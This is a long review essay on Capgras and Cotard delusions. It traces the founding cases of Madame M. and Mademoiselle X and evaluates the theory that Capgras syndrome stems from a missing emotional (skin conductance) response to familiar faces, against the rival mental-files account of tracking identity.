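# Capgras and Cotard Syndromes: What They Show About Emotion, the Sense of Reality and Conscious Experience

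## The two syndromes and what patients say

A person with Capgras syndrome believes that a near-identical double has replaced someone they know, most often a spouse, parent or child. Patients with Cotard syndrome make strange claims mostly about themselves, such as that they have no stomach, cannot think, are dead or do not exist. Ellis and Lewis (2001), reviewing research on Capgras syndrome, mention Alan Davies, a teacher in Britain who was convinced after a car crash that his wife Christine had died in it and that the woman now living with him was an impostor. He sued the other driver for the distress this caused him, and won. *Cotard Syndrome in Neurological and Psychiatric Patients* (Ramirez-Bermudez and colleagues, 2010) describes an eighteen-year-old woman in Mexico City who was recovering from what was probably a viral infection of the brain. She told her doctors "I have no heart",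 and said several times that she did not exist, because she could not feel herself.

Psychiatrists call beliefs like these delusions, meaning false beliefs that a person holds with conviction despite plain evidence against them. Many delusions are fairly easy to understand, at least in outline. A man who thinks the police are watching him is wrong about something that does happen to people. It is much harder to understand how anyone could look at a wife of many years, agree that she looks exactly like herself, and conclude that she is somebody else. And a person who says "I do not exist" seems to disprove the claim by making it. Yet the young woman in Mexico City was by then alert, fluent and coherent.

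### Madame M. and her doubles

Capgras syndrome is named after the French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras, who presented a case of it in 1923 with his intern Reboul-Lachaux. *Approche clinique du syndrome de Capgras ou « illusion des sosies »* (Le Vacon, 2006) retells the case. The patient, Madame M., was 53. She said that someone had abducted her children and left doubles in their place, and that those of her children who had died were not really dead, because doubles had died instead. By her account, more than two thousand doubles had replaced her daughter in five years, and eighty had replaced her husband, who she thought had probably been murdered. She said that neighbours, servants, nurses, doctors and fellow patients also had doubles, and that several doubles of herself went about acting in her place. She called the doubles *sosies*, a French word for look-alikes that comes from Sosia,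 a slave in a Roman comedy by Plautus who meets the god Mercury disguised as him.

Madame M., the founding case, also had delusions of grandeur, of persecution and about her own parentage, and she believed the doubles were part of a larger plot. Most later patients, as Ellis and Lewis point out, name only people to whom they are emotionally close. Some say the same of a pet, or of tools and ornaments around the house, though one patient rarely reports doubles of both people and things. Blind people have also been reported to have the syndrome, so it cannot always depend on seeing a face. Le Vacon observes that patients seldom seem much troubled about where the original has gone, and that to them he or she is just "away". Davies was unusual in grieving for Christine. Patients can be wholly preoccupied with the double, however, and some have been ready to kill the supposed impostor.

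Capgras saw that Madame M. recognised the likeness but denied the identity, which is different from the ordinary mistake of taking a stranger for a relative. He thought that feelings of familiarity and strangeness normally compete when we recognise someone, as people notice when they meet a friend after twenty years, but not when we see the people we live with. Madame M. saw that the face in front of her matched the one she remembered, but the two felt emotionally different to her, so she called the person a double. Capgras wrote that her delusion was "the conclusion of an affective judgement", meaning one based on felt emotion. He was guessing from one very ill patient and had measured nothing, but neuropsychologists returned to a similar idea about seventy years later.

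### Cotard's patients

In June 1880 Jules Cotard, a Parisian neurologist who worked at a private asylum in Vanves, described to a medical society a patient he called Mademoiselle X. She said that she had no brain, nerves, chest, stomach or bowels, and that only the skin and bones of a "disorganised" body were left. She also said that she had no soul and that neither God nor the devil existed. She believed that she did not need food, could not die a natural death and would exist for ever unless somebody burned her. She begged people to do this and several times tried to burn herself. The account appears in *Études sur les maladies cérébrales et mentales*, a collection of Cotard's papers that his colleague Jules Falret assembled after his death and published in 1891.

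She entered the asylum in 1874, at the age of 43. Her illness had begun at least two years earlier with a kind of cracking in her back that echoed in her head. She then suffered anguish, attempted suicide more than once and became convinced that God had damned her, among other things for making her first communion badly. The denials began soon after she arrived at the asylum.

Two details in Cotard's notes bear on almost everything that researchers have argued about since. First, her doctors could push pins deep into her skin over most of her body and she showed no sign of pain, though touch and her other senses seemed normal. Second, by 1880 she was much less anxious and laughed, joked and teased people, but she insisted as energetically as before that she had no brain and no bowels. Despair may still have started the belief, but it is hard to say that in 1880 the belief was simply an expression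 of her despair.

In 1882 Cotard named the condition *délire des négations*, the delusion of negations. He wrote that such patients, when asked their name or age, say they have none, and when shown a rose, say it is not a rose. His case notes describe many such denials. One man had general paralysis, a dementing brain disease that doctors later traced to syphilis. He pulled at his own nose while saying that he had no nose, and he maintained that he never ate, though he ate enormously. A woman of 43 said that she was neither dead nor alive, and begged her doctors to open her veins and see for themselves that she had no blood. Another, aged 51, refused to recognise her husband and children, said that Paris no longer existed, and declared that her daughter was a devil in disguise. Her claim about her daughter, made forty years before the case of Madame M., is close to a Capgras delusion.

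Cotard also noticed that agitated, anxious patients were more likely to think themselves immortal, while patients in a stupor were more likely to think themselves dead. Some went back and forth between the two beliefs as their condition changed. Those who thought themselves immortal groaned about it and asked to be delivered from it.

Cotard's explanation started from ordinary melancholia, roughly what psychiatrists now call severe depression. Melancholic patients complain that their head feels empty, that they no longer love anyone, that they cannot even suffer. A sort of veil comes between them and the world, and it thickens as the illness worsens. Cotard thought that the patients who denied everything differed from these only in degree, so that someone who at first complains of having no heart, meaning no feelings, ends up claiming to have no body. He recorded that numbness to pain was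 common among those who denied everything, but declined to say how much it contributed to their beliefs.

### How far the denials go

Later clinicians added to the list. Billon (2016), in *Making Sense of the Cotard Syndrome*, sorts the denials by what the patient denies. The most common concern the body. One patient said, "I used to have a heart. I have something which beats in its place." Others deny having a mind, memories, feelings or any thoughts ("If I had a brain I would think, but I do not think"). Others say that they are dead, and some say that they do not exist. These two claims differ, because a person who believes in an afterlife can think they have died and still exist. A nineteenth-century patient told his doctor, "You are talking to yourself in me." Other denials concern the patient's family, doctors or city, or the whole world. A few patients deny that time exists, or that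 it passes.

Writers on Cotard syndrome usually quote figures from Berrios and Luque's 1995 analysis of 100 published cases. *Cotard's syndrome associated with suicide attempt-related delirium* (Flach, Varga and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of these patients had symptoms of depression, 86% had delusional denials about the body, and 69% denied existing. A less well-known figure from the 1995 analysis is that 55% believed they were immortal. At least 24 patients must therefore have both denied existing and claimed to be immortal, though not necessarily at the same time. Berrios and Luque also found that the patients fell into three groups. One had psychotic depression (depression with delusions), another had the denials with little sign of depression, and a mixed group had anxiety and depression and heard voices.

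These percentages describe cases that doctors chose to write up, and a patient who says she does not exist is much more likely to appear in a journal than one who says her bowels have stopped working. So the 69% is probably too high for patients in general. Even among the published patients, nearly a third did not deny existing, which is a reason for caution when philosophers treat "I do not exist" as the core of the syndrome.

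Cotard's syndrome may not be a single syndrome. Young and Leafhead, who proposed one of the main psychological accounts of it, observed in 1996 that no symptom or group of symptoms appears in every patient Cotard described. They thought "Cotard's syndrome" was at best the name of an idealised pattern. Neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11, the manuals psychiatrists use for diagnosis, lists it as a separate diagnosis. Billon accepts Young and Leafhead's point and sensibly concludes that an account of the syndrome need not cover every denial on the list, but should cover some of the common ones (body, mind, life, existence). Since these so often occur together in one patient, an account that covers all four is better. That is difficult, because researchers built the best-known recent models around the claim to be dead or to lack parts of the body, and it is not clear that those models can explain a person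 who says she does not think.

### Who gets them, and how often

Both syndromes occur in a wide and overlapping range of illnesses. Capgras syndrome most often accompanies schizophrenia, especially the paranoid kind, but Le Vacon also lists depression, mania, dementia, epilepsy, head injury, stroke and viral encephalitis (inflammation of the brain). Carbone, Merati and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Imposter*, describe a woman of 73 who probably had Lewy body dementia, a degenerative disease that commonly brings visual hallucinations and fluctuating attention. She believed that a slightly taller man with a deeper voice had taken her husband's place, although she knew that her husband had died five years earlier.

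Cotard syndrome usually occurs in severe depression. LITFL's *Cotard syndrome*, an entry on a medical education website, also lists schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, head injury, disease of the brain's blood vessels and encephalitis. Several causes often act together. Flach and colleagues' patient was a man of 88 who had taken an overdose while deeply depressed and then became delirious. He said that he was in the morgue and would soon go to the crematorium, but also that he no longer had even his bones, because he had already been cremated. He admitted the overdose but insisted that "that is not why he died". His confusion came and went, but the belief persisted when he was more lucid, so delirium alone does not account for it.

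Nobody has found one injury that all these patients share. In *A Neuropsychiatric Analysis of the Cotard Delusion*, Sahoo and Josephs looked at twelve people with Cotard delusions. Seven had damage on the right side of the brain or on both sides, while others had different changes or none that fitted the pattern. Some patients have had both syndromes, at the same time or one after the other, which is a large part of why researchers study them together.

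Ramirez-Bermudez and colleagues counted Cotard cases in the records of inpatients with mental or behavioural disturbances at Mexico's national institute of neurology and neurosurgery between March 2007 and May 2009. Of the 842 with a neurological illness, only the young woman with encephalitis had the syndrome. Of the 479 with a psychiatric illness, three had it, all with psychotic depression; none of the 150 patients with schizophrenia did. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and patients in a specialist hospital don't represent the general population. Capgras syndrome is hard to count for a different reason. According to Le Vacon, doctors usually record it as a secondary feature of another diagnosis, so the figures are scattered.

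### Sweat, feeling, experience and belief

When a woman sees her husband come into the room, her sweat glands respond slightly within a few seconds. This is an autonomic response, an involuntary change in the body that she may not notice. She may also feel pleased to see him, which is a felt emotion. He looks familiar to her, he seems to be really there, and the seeing seems to be hers. Philosophers call what it is like for her to see him phenomenal experience, and it includes any emotion she feels. Finally, she believes that the man is her husband.

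Writers on Capgras and Cotard syndromes have not always distinguished between emotions, moods, other mental states vaguely like emotions, and the brain mechanisms underlying all of them, which usually occur together. Billon complains, with some justification, that "affect" in this literature can mean any of the four. The difference matters because the evidence for each is of a different sort. Measuring how much a person sweats, for example, doesn't show what they feel.

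Researchers can measure arousal through sweat, which conducts electricity. When a person is aroused, more sweat rises in the ducts of the skin, even if none reaches the surface. In the method Ellis and Lewis describe, the experimenter attaches electrodes to the undersides of two fingers of one hand, applies a small voltage (typically 1.22 volts), and tracks how well the skin conducts while the person looks at pictures. A brief rise in conductance that peaks one to five seconds after a face appears is called a skin conductance response. In most people, familiar faces produce considerably larger responses than strangers' faces, but they did not in the few Capgras patients researchers have tested.

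The same method shows that the body can respond to a face the person does not consciously recognise. People with prosopagnosia, usually after damage low in the right temporal lobe, lose overt recognition, the conscious knowledge of whose face they are looking at, although they may still know the person by voice. Yet some of them still have larger skin conductance responses to faces they used to know than to unfamiliar faces. This is called covert recognition, an autonomic response without the belief that the face belongs to someone they know.

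People can also feel that something is unreal without believing it. In depersonalisation they feel detached from their body, thoughts or feelings, and in derealisation the world around them feels unreal, but in both they know that this is only how things seem. One of the Mexican patients, a 48-year-old musician, had had many such episodes, which lasted hours or days and never involved a delusion. Then, during a severe depression, he stared at his hands, said that he did not have hands, and said that the hospitals and the doctors did not exist. We can't tell from his case history whether he had the same experience as before and this time believed it, or whether the experience itself was different. Billon's theory of Cotard syndrome is based largely on the similarity between what people say in episodes without delusions and what Cotard patients say.

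Philosophers and neurologists hope to learn from such patients what emotion and the sense of reality add to conscious experience. The sense of reality is the usually unnoticed impression that oneself and one's surroundings are really there. A patient who sees faces clearly, hears voices correctly and argues in whole sentences, yet finds his wife strange or himself absent, seems to have lost one part of experience and kept most of the rest. How much patients keep varies. Mademoiselle X could not feel pinpricks, and another of the Mexican patients, who told the doctor examining his eyes that he had no eyes, scored only 19 out of 30 on a standard test of mental functioning. Where seeing, hearing and reasoning do seem largely intact, the questions are what the patient has lost and whether he would notice losing it.

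## Capgras syndrome as a missing emotional response to known faces

The best-tested explanation of Capgras syndrome is that the patient has lost an emotional response to faces he still recognises. Capgras guessed something similar in 1923. Ellis and Young (1990) developed the modern version in *Accounting for Delusional Misidentifications*, where they made the idea testable by linking it to psychological findings about prosopagnosia.

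In *The interview* (Workman, 2008), Karel de Pauw, a psychiatrist who later worked with Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young, recalled that his wife, also a psychiatrist, went up to Ellis after a talk on prosopagnosia and asked what test he would suggest for a patient with Capgras syndrome. Young recalled in the same conversation that researchers had already noticed that the two conditions tend to follow damage to similar parts of the brain. Many were interested in the idea that one was a variant of the other, but Ellis thought they might be opposites.

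### From seeing a face to responding to it

The usual model of face recognition at the time, which Ellis and Lewis described in their review, was a single sequence of steps, none of which involved emotion. First, the visual system builds a description of the face. If the description matches a face the viewer knows, it activates a stored record of that face. The record then activates a representation of the person, which her voice can also activate. This representation gives the viewer access to what he knows about her, such as her job and her name.

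This model did not easily explain covert recognition in prosopagnosia. In 1984 the neuropsychologist R. M. Bauer reported covert recognition in a patient, LF, and proposed that the brain handles faces by two routes. The ventral route runs from the visual cortex through the lower part of the temporal lobe and identifies the face. The dorsal route runs higher up, through the parietal lobe, and registers that the face matters to the viewer. Both end in the limbic system, a group of structures that includes the amygdala and plays a large part in emotion and arousal. LF had lost the ventral route but kept the dorsal one, so his skin responded to people he could not name.

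Ellis and Young proposed that the reverse happens in Capgras syndrome. If a man's ventral route works but his dorsal route does not, his wife's face still matches the one he remembers, and he can say who she looks like, where she works and when they married. But he doesn't feel the slight arousal that normally goes with seeing someone close. He therefore has good evidence that the woman is his wife, but his body's response doesn't confirm it. Ellis and Young suggested that he then adopts "some sort of rationalization strategy" and decides that she is an impostor, a dummy or a robot, depending on the technology of his time.

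People with prosopagnosia who show covert recognition respond physically to familiar faces without knowing whose they are. Ellis and Young called Capgras syndrome a potential mirror image of this condition because, on this account, Capgras patients know whose faces they are seeing but lack the bodily response. If so, they "will not show the normally appropriate skin conductance responses to familiar faces".

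The account has considerable support even without that measurement. It fits the fact that patients readily agree that the supposed impostor looks like the person they know, since the part of the brain that identifies faces should still be working. *Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) adds a reason why the belief usually concerns a spouse, parent or child. People expect a "glow" when they see someone they love but not when they see a postman, so its absence calls for an explanation only in the first case. The older psychoanalytic theory holds that a patient disowns his mother because he has become aware of desiring her. As Hirstein and Ramachandran observed, this is a much weaker explanation for patients who think an impostor has replaced the dog.

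### Where the two routes part

The anatomy in the 1990 account has not lasted. Hirstein and Ramachandran gave four reasons for doubting that the missing emotional response normally travels by the dorsal route. First, when Capgras patients have damage towards the back of the brain, it is more often in the temporal lobes than in the parietal or occipital lobes. Second, the dorsal route carries mainly peripheral vision, whereas we look straight at people we talk to. Third, the ventral route, unlike the dorsal route, has dense connections to the amygdala. Fourth, some Capgras patients have trouble with faces generally, which suggests damage to the ventral route. Hirstein and Ramachandran placed the disconnection between the face-processing areas of the temporal lobe and the limbic system, particularly the amygdala.

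Breen, Caine and Coltheart (2000), in *Models of face recognition and delusional misidentification*, reviewed the literature and found no evidence that the dorsal route can recognise anything or produce an emotional response to familiar people. In their model, only the ventral pathway recognises faces, and it then splits into two branches, one leading to what the viewer knows about the person and the other to an emotional response. A patient with damage to the first branch may respond emotionally to his wife's face without knowing it is hers, while a patient with damage to the second will know whose face it is but have no emotional response. Damage before the split ought to abolish both the knowledge and the emotional response, which would help to explain why only some people with prosopagnosia have covert recognition.

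Ellis and Young's comparison still holds, though the two routes now share their first half. Ellis and Lewis accepted most of the revision, but thought it overlooked a region on the upper route that may help identify faces. They also added a component, arguing that the brain must compare the emotional response a face should evoke with the response it did evoke. Otherwise nothing in the model would detect a missing response. They admitted that nobody knew how such a comparison would work. This gap matters because the theory requires the absence of a response to affect the patient.

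### Five patients and a loud tone

Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, tested the prediction on five psychiatric patients with the syndrome, five psychiatric patients without it who were on similar antipsychotic drugs, and five middle-aged members of the public. Electrodes measured their skin conductance while they looked at famous and unknown faces. The two comparison groups responded more to the famous faces, but the Capgras patients responded about equally to both kinds.

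Without the psychiatric comparison group, the result could have been attributed to medication or to mental illness in general. The researchers also played a loud tone several times to check whether the patients' skin hardly responded to anything. People usually respond strongly to the first tone and less to each repetition as they get used to it. The Capgras patients' responses were as large as those of the healthy group and at first faded at the same rate, so their sweat glands and the nerves that control them were evidently working.

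This is still the main group study of the syndrome, and it has weaknesses besides having only five patients. The Capgras patients' responses to faces were small in absolute terms. The published comparison expresses each response as a fraction of that person's largest one, a standard correction for differences in how much people sweat, but a real difference between famous and unknown faces is still easier to miss when responses are small. The patients' responses to loud tones rule out a general autonomic failure. However, a loud tone is a much cruder stimulus than a photograph, so it remains possible that these patients would have failed to respond to any mildly emotional picture, even one without a face.

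### DS and the telephone

In the same year, Hirstein and Ramachandran described DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man who had fractured his skull in a traffic accident. He spent three weeks in a coma, then recovered his speech and most of his other abilities over the following year. He struck them as alert and fairly intelligent, but he believed that his father was an impostor and, less firmly, that his mother was too. "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father," he said. When asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, he was as puzzled as his doctors, and suggested that his father might have hired the man to look after him.

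According to his parents, DS never took them for impostors on the telephone. This is to be expected if the connection between the face areas and the amygdala was broken, because the amygdala receives signals from all the senses and his father's voice could still reach it. It also shows that DS had not forgotten his parents and had no general wish to disown them. The only evidence is the parents' word, since nobody measured his response to their voices. The theory also does not explain why hearing his father's voice did not help when they were in the same room, where his father presumably talked too. If an emotional response to the voice is enough to make a father seem genuine on the telephone, the lack of a response to his face must somehow outweigh it when DS sees and hears him at the same time.

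As a remedy, DS's father walked into his room one day and announced that the man who had been living there was an impostor, that he had sent the impostor away to China, and that he himself was the real father. DS agreed for a short time, but a week later he said that the impostor had come back. His father thought that even during the improvement, DS had accepted him intellectually but not emotionally. One anecdote doesn't prove much, but if his father's face still failed to produce an emotional response, that would help explain why the belief returned.

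Hirstein and Ramachandran measured DS's skin conductance on three occasions over six weeks. They showed him each photograph for two seconds, waited for his skin conductance to settle, usually for 15 to 25 seconds, and recorded the largest response. The familiar faces were people he had delusions about (his parents, his grandfather and himself) and celebrities such as Bill Clinton and Elizabeth Taylor. The unfamiliar faces came from other people's family albums. Six undergraduates did the same test. DS's mean skin conductance responses, in microsiemens, were as follows:

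| Session | Familiar faces | Unfamiliar faces |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12 (7 photographs) | 0.03 (8 photographs) |
| Second | 0.64 (3 photographs) | 0.55 (13 photographs) |
| Third | 0.46 (7 photographs) | 0.72 (16 photographs) |

The difference was not statistically significant in any of the three sessions, whereas five of the six students responded significantly more to familiar faces. Writers on Capgras syndrome often report the result in about this much detail, which makes it seem clearer than it is.

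In the first session DS responded, on average, four times as strongly to familiar faces as to unfamiliar ones. This is the normal direction, and the ratio was larger than those of two of the students. The difference wasn't significant because his responses to the seven familiar faces varied so much. The sixth student responded twice as strongly to familiar faces as to unfamiliar ones (0.54 against 0.27), and this difference wasn't significant either, though the student presumably had no damage to the pathway to the amygdala. DS saw only three familiar photographs in his second session, but two of the students also saw only three and still showed a clear difference. The third session, in which DS responded more to strangers than to his family and the celebrities, is the best evidence that something was wrong.

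In the later sessions, DS's average responses to strangers' faces were 0.55 and 0.72 microsiemens, while no student averaged more than 0.27. Sweating varies a lot between people and from day to day, so these figures need not mean much. But DS responded to nearly every face and no more strongly to the ones he knew, which does not look like a missing response. Young told Workman that the Capgras patients he had tested "show no skin conductance response to faces at all", which isn't true of DS. If a patient is equally aroused by his father and by a stranger, he lacks a difference between the two responses, and it is less obvious that he would say he feels nothing toward his father.

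Other tests suggested that DS's emotions were otherwise normal. He laughed, became impatient, responded normally to sudden noises and deep breathing, and could tell which emotions people in photographs were expressing. He correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same stranger in 14 of 16 trials, while four healthy people made no mistakes. In another test, he mistook photographs of one woman for photographs of several different women, and Hirstein and Ramachandran based a second theory on this result. Hirstein and Ramachandran called the skin conductance result "highly tentative" and said it needed to be confirmed in other patients.

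### Voices, a son and a daughter

If a face can lose its emotional effect while a voice keeps it, the reverse should also be possible. In *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices*, Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues (2001) reported what seems to be such a case in HL, a sighted patient with what looked like Capgras syndrome for voices. HL's skin responded normally to faces but less than normally to famous voices. Such a delusion would arise only when the patient recognised someone by voice alone, so it could easily go undiagnosed. Together, HL and DS are good evidence against a single emotional response to the whole person, because losing that response would affect faces and voices alike. However, HL also had difficulty recognising famous voices, so this is not a pure case of intact recognition without a response.

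*Catching the imposter in the brain* (Nuara, Nicolini and colleagues, 2020) reports the measurement missing from the case of DS, but in a different patient. This man believed that an impostor had replaced his son, but only when he was looking at his son. He had no such belief about his daughter. The researchers measured his arousal through skin conductance and with an infrared camera. His arousal was greater when he saw his daughter's face than when he saw his son's face or strangers' faces. His children's voices produced about equal arousal, and more than strangers' voices did. He therefore responded less to his son than to his daughter only when he saw their faces, which matched his belief. A large cyst was pressing on the front of his right temporal lobe, and the frontal lobes on both sides were less active than normal.

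The match is impressive, and because the patient is compared with himself, it does not depend on how much he sweats overall. But the simple version of the theory has trouble explaining it, because a break between the face areas and the amygdala should affect his response to his daughter's face as well as his son's. Perhaps damage can be patchy enough to spare the response to one child. Alternatively, the belief may have come first, since a man who is sure he is looking at a stranger may respond as he would to one.

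That second possibility is harder to apply to the 1997 patients, who showed no extra response to famous faces. If it were correct, a patient who doesn't doubt that a photograph shows a particular film star should respond to it normally. The two kinds of evidence therefore support each other to some extent. The tests with famous faces make it unlikely that the belief alone removes the response, and the tests with the son and daughter show that the response can be missing for exactly the person the patient rejects.

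Brighetti, Bonifacci and colleagues (2007), in *Far from the heart far from the eye*, showed YY, a patient with Capgras syndrome and no brain damage, photographs of family members and of similar-looking strangers of the same sex and age. Eight other people did the same test with their own families. YY responded no more strongly to the family faces than to the strangers, and looked at the eyes less often and for less time than the others did. Across all nine people, those who looked longer at their relatives' eyes responded more strongly to their relatives' faces (a correlation of 0.77). An emotional response may make people look at the eyes longer, or looking less at the eyes may weaken the response. DS, too, examined faces detail by detail instead of as a whole. If the way a patient looks at faces can weaken the response, the patient might lack it even when the pathway behind the face areas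 is intact.

### Recognition without awareness comes in two kinds

Covert recognition has behavioural signs as well as an autonomic one, the rise in skin conductance when people sweat more at a known face. Researchers have found two of the behavioural signs by timing people's answers. In one task, a name appears together with a face, and the person must say quickly whether the name belongs to, say, a politician. People are slower if the face is an actor's. In another, a face appears just before a name, and people are quicker to say that the name is famous if the face belonged to the same person, an effect psychologists call priming. Some people with prosopagnosia show both effects with faces they cannot identify. They may also find it easier to learn to pair a face with its true name than with a false one.

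Bauer's patient LF showed both autonomic and behavioural signs of covert face recognition, so the two may have come from the same process. If they did, a Capgras patient who lacked one should also lack the other. Ellis, Lewis and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Automatic without autonomic responses to familiar faces* with BP, a woman with the syndrome. Her skin conductance responses did not differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces, but she performed normally on tests of priming and of interference between faces and names.

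BP's results fit Breen and colleagues' model well. In that model, priming and interference can come from the branch that leads to knowledge about the person. That branch was intact in BP, and only the branch that leads to the emotional response had failed. The results also narrow Ellis and Young's 1990 proposal that Capgras syndrome impairs the processes behind covert recognition. If BP is typical, most of those processes survive, and Capgras syndrome is the mirror image of prosopagnosia only in the autonomic response. But BP is one patient, and the argument requires both her missing autonomic response and her normal priming and interference to be reliable.

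The comparison also depends on Capgras patients consciously recognising faces as well as anyone. Young said in 2008 that their scores on famous faces were "pretty much the same as yours or mine would be". However, Fiacconi, Barkley and colleagues (2014), in *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*, point out that two of the four patients who took such a test in the 1997 study were poor at telling whether a face was famous and at giving the person's occupation.

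Fiacconi and colleagues examined a man of 79, JH, who had Lewy body dementia and often took his wife for an impostor. He had to pick the famous face from a pair, then the famous voice, then the famous name. He did worse than healthy people of his age on faces and voices but just as well on names, even though the names and faces belonged to the same celebrities. He said he was certain on two of the 64 face trials, while the healthy group averaged 18. A man with the same dementia but without Capgras syndrome performed normally throughout, so the dementia alone is unlikely to explain JH's results.

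One reading is that the syndrome involves ordinary damage to face recognition, and that it was a mistake to treat it as the opposite of prosopagnosia. Fiacconi and colleagues prefer the explanation that arousal may be part of how we judge a face familiar. In earlier experiments by other researchers, healthy people who felt a slight vibration while looking at a new face were more likely to say that they had seen it before. Famous faces and voices usually produce more arousal than unknown ones, but famous names apparently do not, which would explain why JH had trouble with faces and voices but not names. However, Fiacconi and colleagues took no skin measurements, so nobody knows whether JH lacked the response. On either reading, it is too strong to say that many Capgras patients recognise faces normally, and roughly accurate to say that a patient recognises that the person he calls an impostor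 looks like his wife.

### Forty-eight people in Lille, and ten patients

The largest skin conductance study relevant to the theory comes from Lille. In *Implicit Recognition of Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces in Schizophrenia*, Ameller and colleagues (2017) compared 16 people with schizophrenia who had disorders of familiarity, 16 with schizophrenia but no such disorders, and 16 healthy people. Each participant viewed ten unknown faces, ten famous ones and ten of people they saw several days a week, such as friends, colleagues or hospital staff. They only had to say whether each face was a man's or a woman's, so they were not trying to recognise anyone.

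Healthy people's responses averaged 0.144 microsiemens for faces they knew personally, 0.101 for famous faces and 0.088 for unknown ones. The patients without disorders of familiarity responded less overall but in the same order (0.067, 0.053 and 0.040). In the patients with such disorders, the three averages (0.037, 0.045 and 0.034) did not differ significantly. These patients took similar medication to the others, and in a later check they could name the people they knew.

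This result supports Ellis and Young's prediction less strongly than it first appears to, even though the study had three times as many patients and used more suitable faces. Famous faces turned out to be a poor substitute for those of personal acquaintances, since even healthy people responded to them only slightly more than to strangers' faces. But the 16 patients were not selected for Capgras syndrome. To be included, a person needed at least one symptom from a short list, which included having felt that a familiar person seemed strange. Eight had symptoms of too little familiarity, five had symptoms of too much, such as taking strangers for people they knew, and three had both. The researchers did not analyse these groups separately because the numbers were too small. If both kinds of patient lack the normal difference in response between familiar and unfamiliar faces, its absence cannot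 by itself explain why one patient believes his wife is an impostor while another takes a stranger for a friend. The patients' responses were also so low that any difference would have been hard to detect.

Evidence from patients who definitely have the syndrome is scarcer. It comes from ten people: the five from 1997, DS, BP, YY, Nuara and colleagues' patient, and HL, whose case concerns voices. By contrast, *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* cites an earlier search of a single medical records database that found 84 people with the delusion. In *What is Capgras delusion*, Coltheart and Davies (2022) expect the emotional response to be missing in patients whose delusion concerns voices, pets or possessions too, but this is still a prediction for pets and possessions.

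All ten patients showed roughly the result the theory predicts, though they differed widely in illness, age and who tested them. This is probably not chance, even though doctors who find a normal result in a single patient may not publish it. It is reasonable to accept that Capgras patients often fail to respond more to faces they know than to faces they don't, but whether all of them fail to is unknown. The missing difference cannot be the whole cause, because people with damage low in the frontal lobes can also lack it without taking anyone for an impostor. Hirstein and Ramachandran, like Coltheart and Davies, suspect that patients must also have a fault in how they weigh their ideas. After some fifteen years of work on the syndrome, Young came to think that the missing response was its core but that several other things also had to go wrong.

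## Capgras syndrome as a failure to keep track of who someone is

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people identify their families by weighing evidence, as the theory of the missing response implies. According to that theory, when a man's body fails to respond to his wife, this counts as evidence that she is someone else. But a man whose wife comes home with dyed hair and a hoarse voice doesn't calculate how much she still resembles herself. He has kept track of her as one particular person, whatever she looks or sounds like. The rival view is that this ability fails in Capgras syndrome, and that emotion plays a smaller part or none at all.

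### Opening a file on someone

*A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* (Wilkinson, 2015) describes the ability to keep track of who someone is in terms of mental files, each of which stores information about one individual. We open a file when we first come across someone and add to it whenever we meet them again. It remains a file on that person even if half of the information in it is false.

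Files can also split and merge. Suppose a woman starts a new job and, after a few weeks of saying hello in the corridor, believes she has one bearded male colleague and two female colleagues with glasses. At a staff gathering, she finds that there are two bearded men and only one woman with glasses, who sometimes wears her hair up. She then splits her file on the man into two and merges her two files on the woman.

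Recognising someone we know involves a similar merger. We open a temporary file for "this person here", retrieve the lasting file we already have, and join the two. Wilkinson gives the example of Mary and her husband George. In the morning Mary glimpses George out of the corner of her eye and then hears him say goodbye. Each time, she connects what she sees or hears with her file on George. During the day she suffers brain damage. When George comes home, she opens a temporary file for the man in the doorway but doesn't connect it to her file on George, and tells him, "You're not George!" She sees his face clearly and remembers their life together, but she has started a new file on him.

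If this is right, telling Mary that the man looks exactly like George will not change her mind, because she already agrees that he does and her belief never rested on his looks. Similarly, his wife's wedding ring and a wedding photograph did not persuade the patient JH, whom Fiacconi and colleagues studied, during his episodes, and he once asked his son how he could be so sure that the woman was his mother. However, healthy people change their minds about who someone is when they see good evidence, as the woman in the new job did. Wilkinson suggests that a failure of tracking may be too basic for such evidence to correct, but this is a conjecture.

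Wilkinson's description of Mary's mistake as a failure to retrieve George's file also has a problem. If she had not retrieved it, she should take the man in front of her for a stranger and have no reason to mention George. Capgras patients constantly compare the supposed impostor with the original, so they must have retrieved the original's file. The fault would have to be a failure to join that file with the one for the supposed impostor.

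Wilkinson leaves open what causes this failure. An emotional response may normally prompt us to connect a face with a file, so that someone who loses the response also loses the connection. Or the response may normally follow the connection, in which case Mary feels nothing for the man because she hasn't identified him as George. Only the second possibility makes emotion secondary, since the first keeps all of Ellis and Young's theory except the step from the missing response to the belief.

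The files account has an advantage in explaining patients whose doubles are themselves replaced by doubles, as Madame M.'s were. She counted more than one new double of her daughter a day, which is about as many as one would expect if she started a new file at most meetings. An emotion theorist has to suppose that she grew used to each impostor and then lost her response to that impostor too, but at that rate she had little time to get used to any of them.

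Wilkinson makes a similar argument about the Frégoli delusion, in which a patient believes that someone he knows has taken on the appearance of a passing stranger. Frégoli patients say with confidence who the person is. Opening the wrong mental file could explain this, because each file is about a particular person. An emotion theorist might instead blame too strong an emotional response, but a sudden feeling of familiarity would more naturally make the patient wonder where he had met the stranger. Perhaps our bodies respond slightly differently to each person we know, so that a response could identify an individual, but nobody has shown that they do.

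In *Singular Thoughts, Seeing Doubles and Delusional Misidentification*, Gerrans reaches a similar position from theories of how people track objects, arguing that we perceive individuals themselves as well as their properties. Wilkinson admits that talk of files is partly a redescription, since nobody has literal files in their head. It is still useful because it separates whom a file is about from what is in it. Whether it explains anything depends on whether patients make mistakes that we would not expect from the missing response.

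### Three women in thirty photographs

DS, the young man who took his father for an impostor, made one such mistake. Hirstein and Ramachandran showed him 30 photographs of the same woman and asked each time whether she was looking at him. In some she looked into the lens, and in others at a point four or eight centimetres to one side. DS said yes every time. At the eighth photograph he said this was a different, older woman: "This is a lady, the other one is a girl." Later he added a third woman, and when questioned at the end he still said there had been three. He divided a second model into two women at about the same point in the series, and he did much the same when he repeated the test two weeks later.

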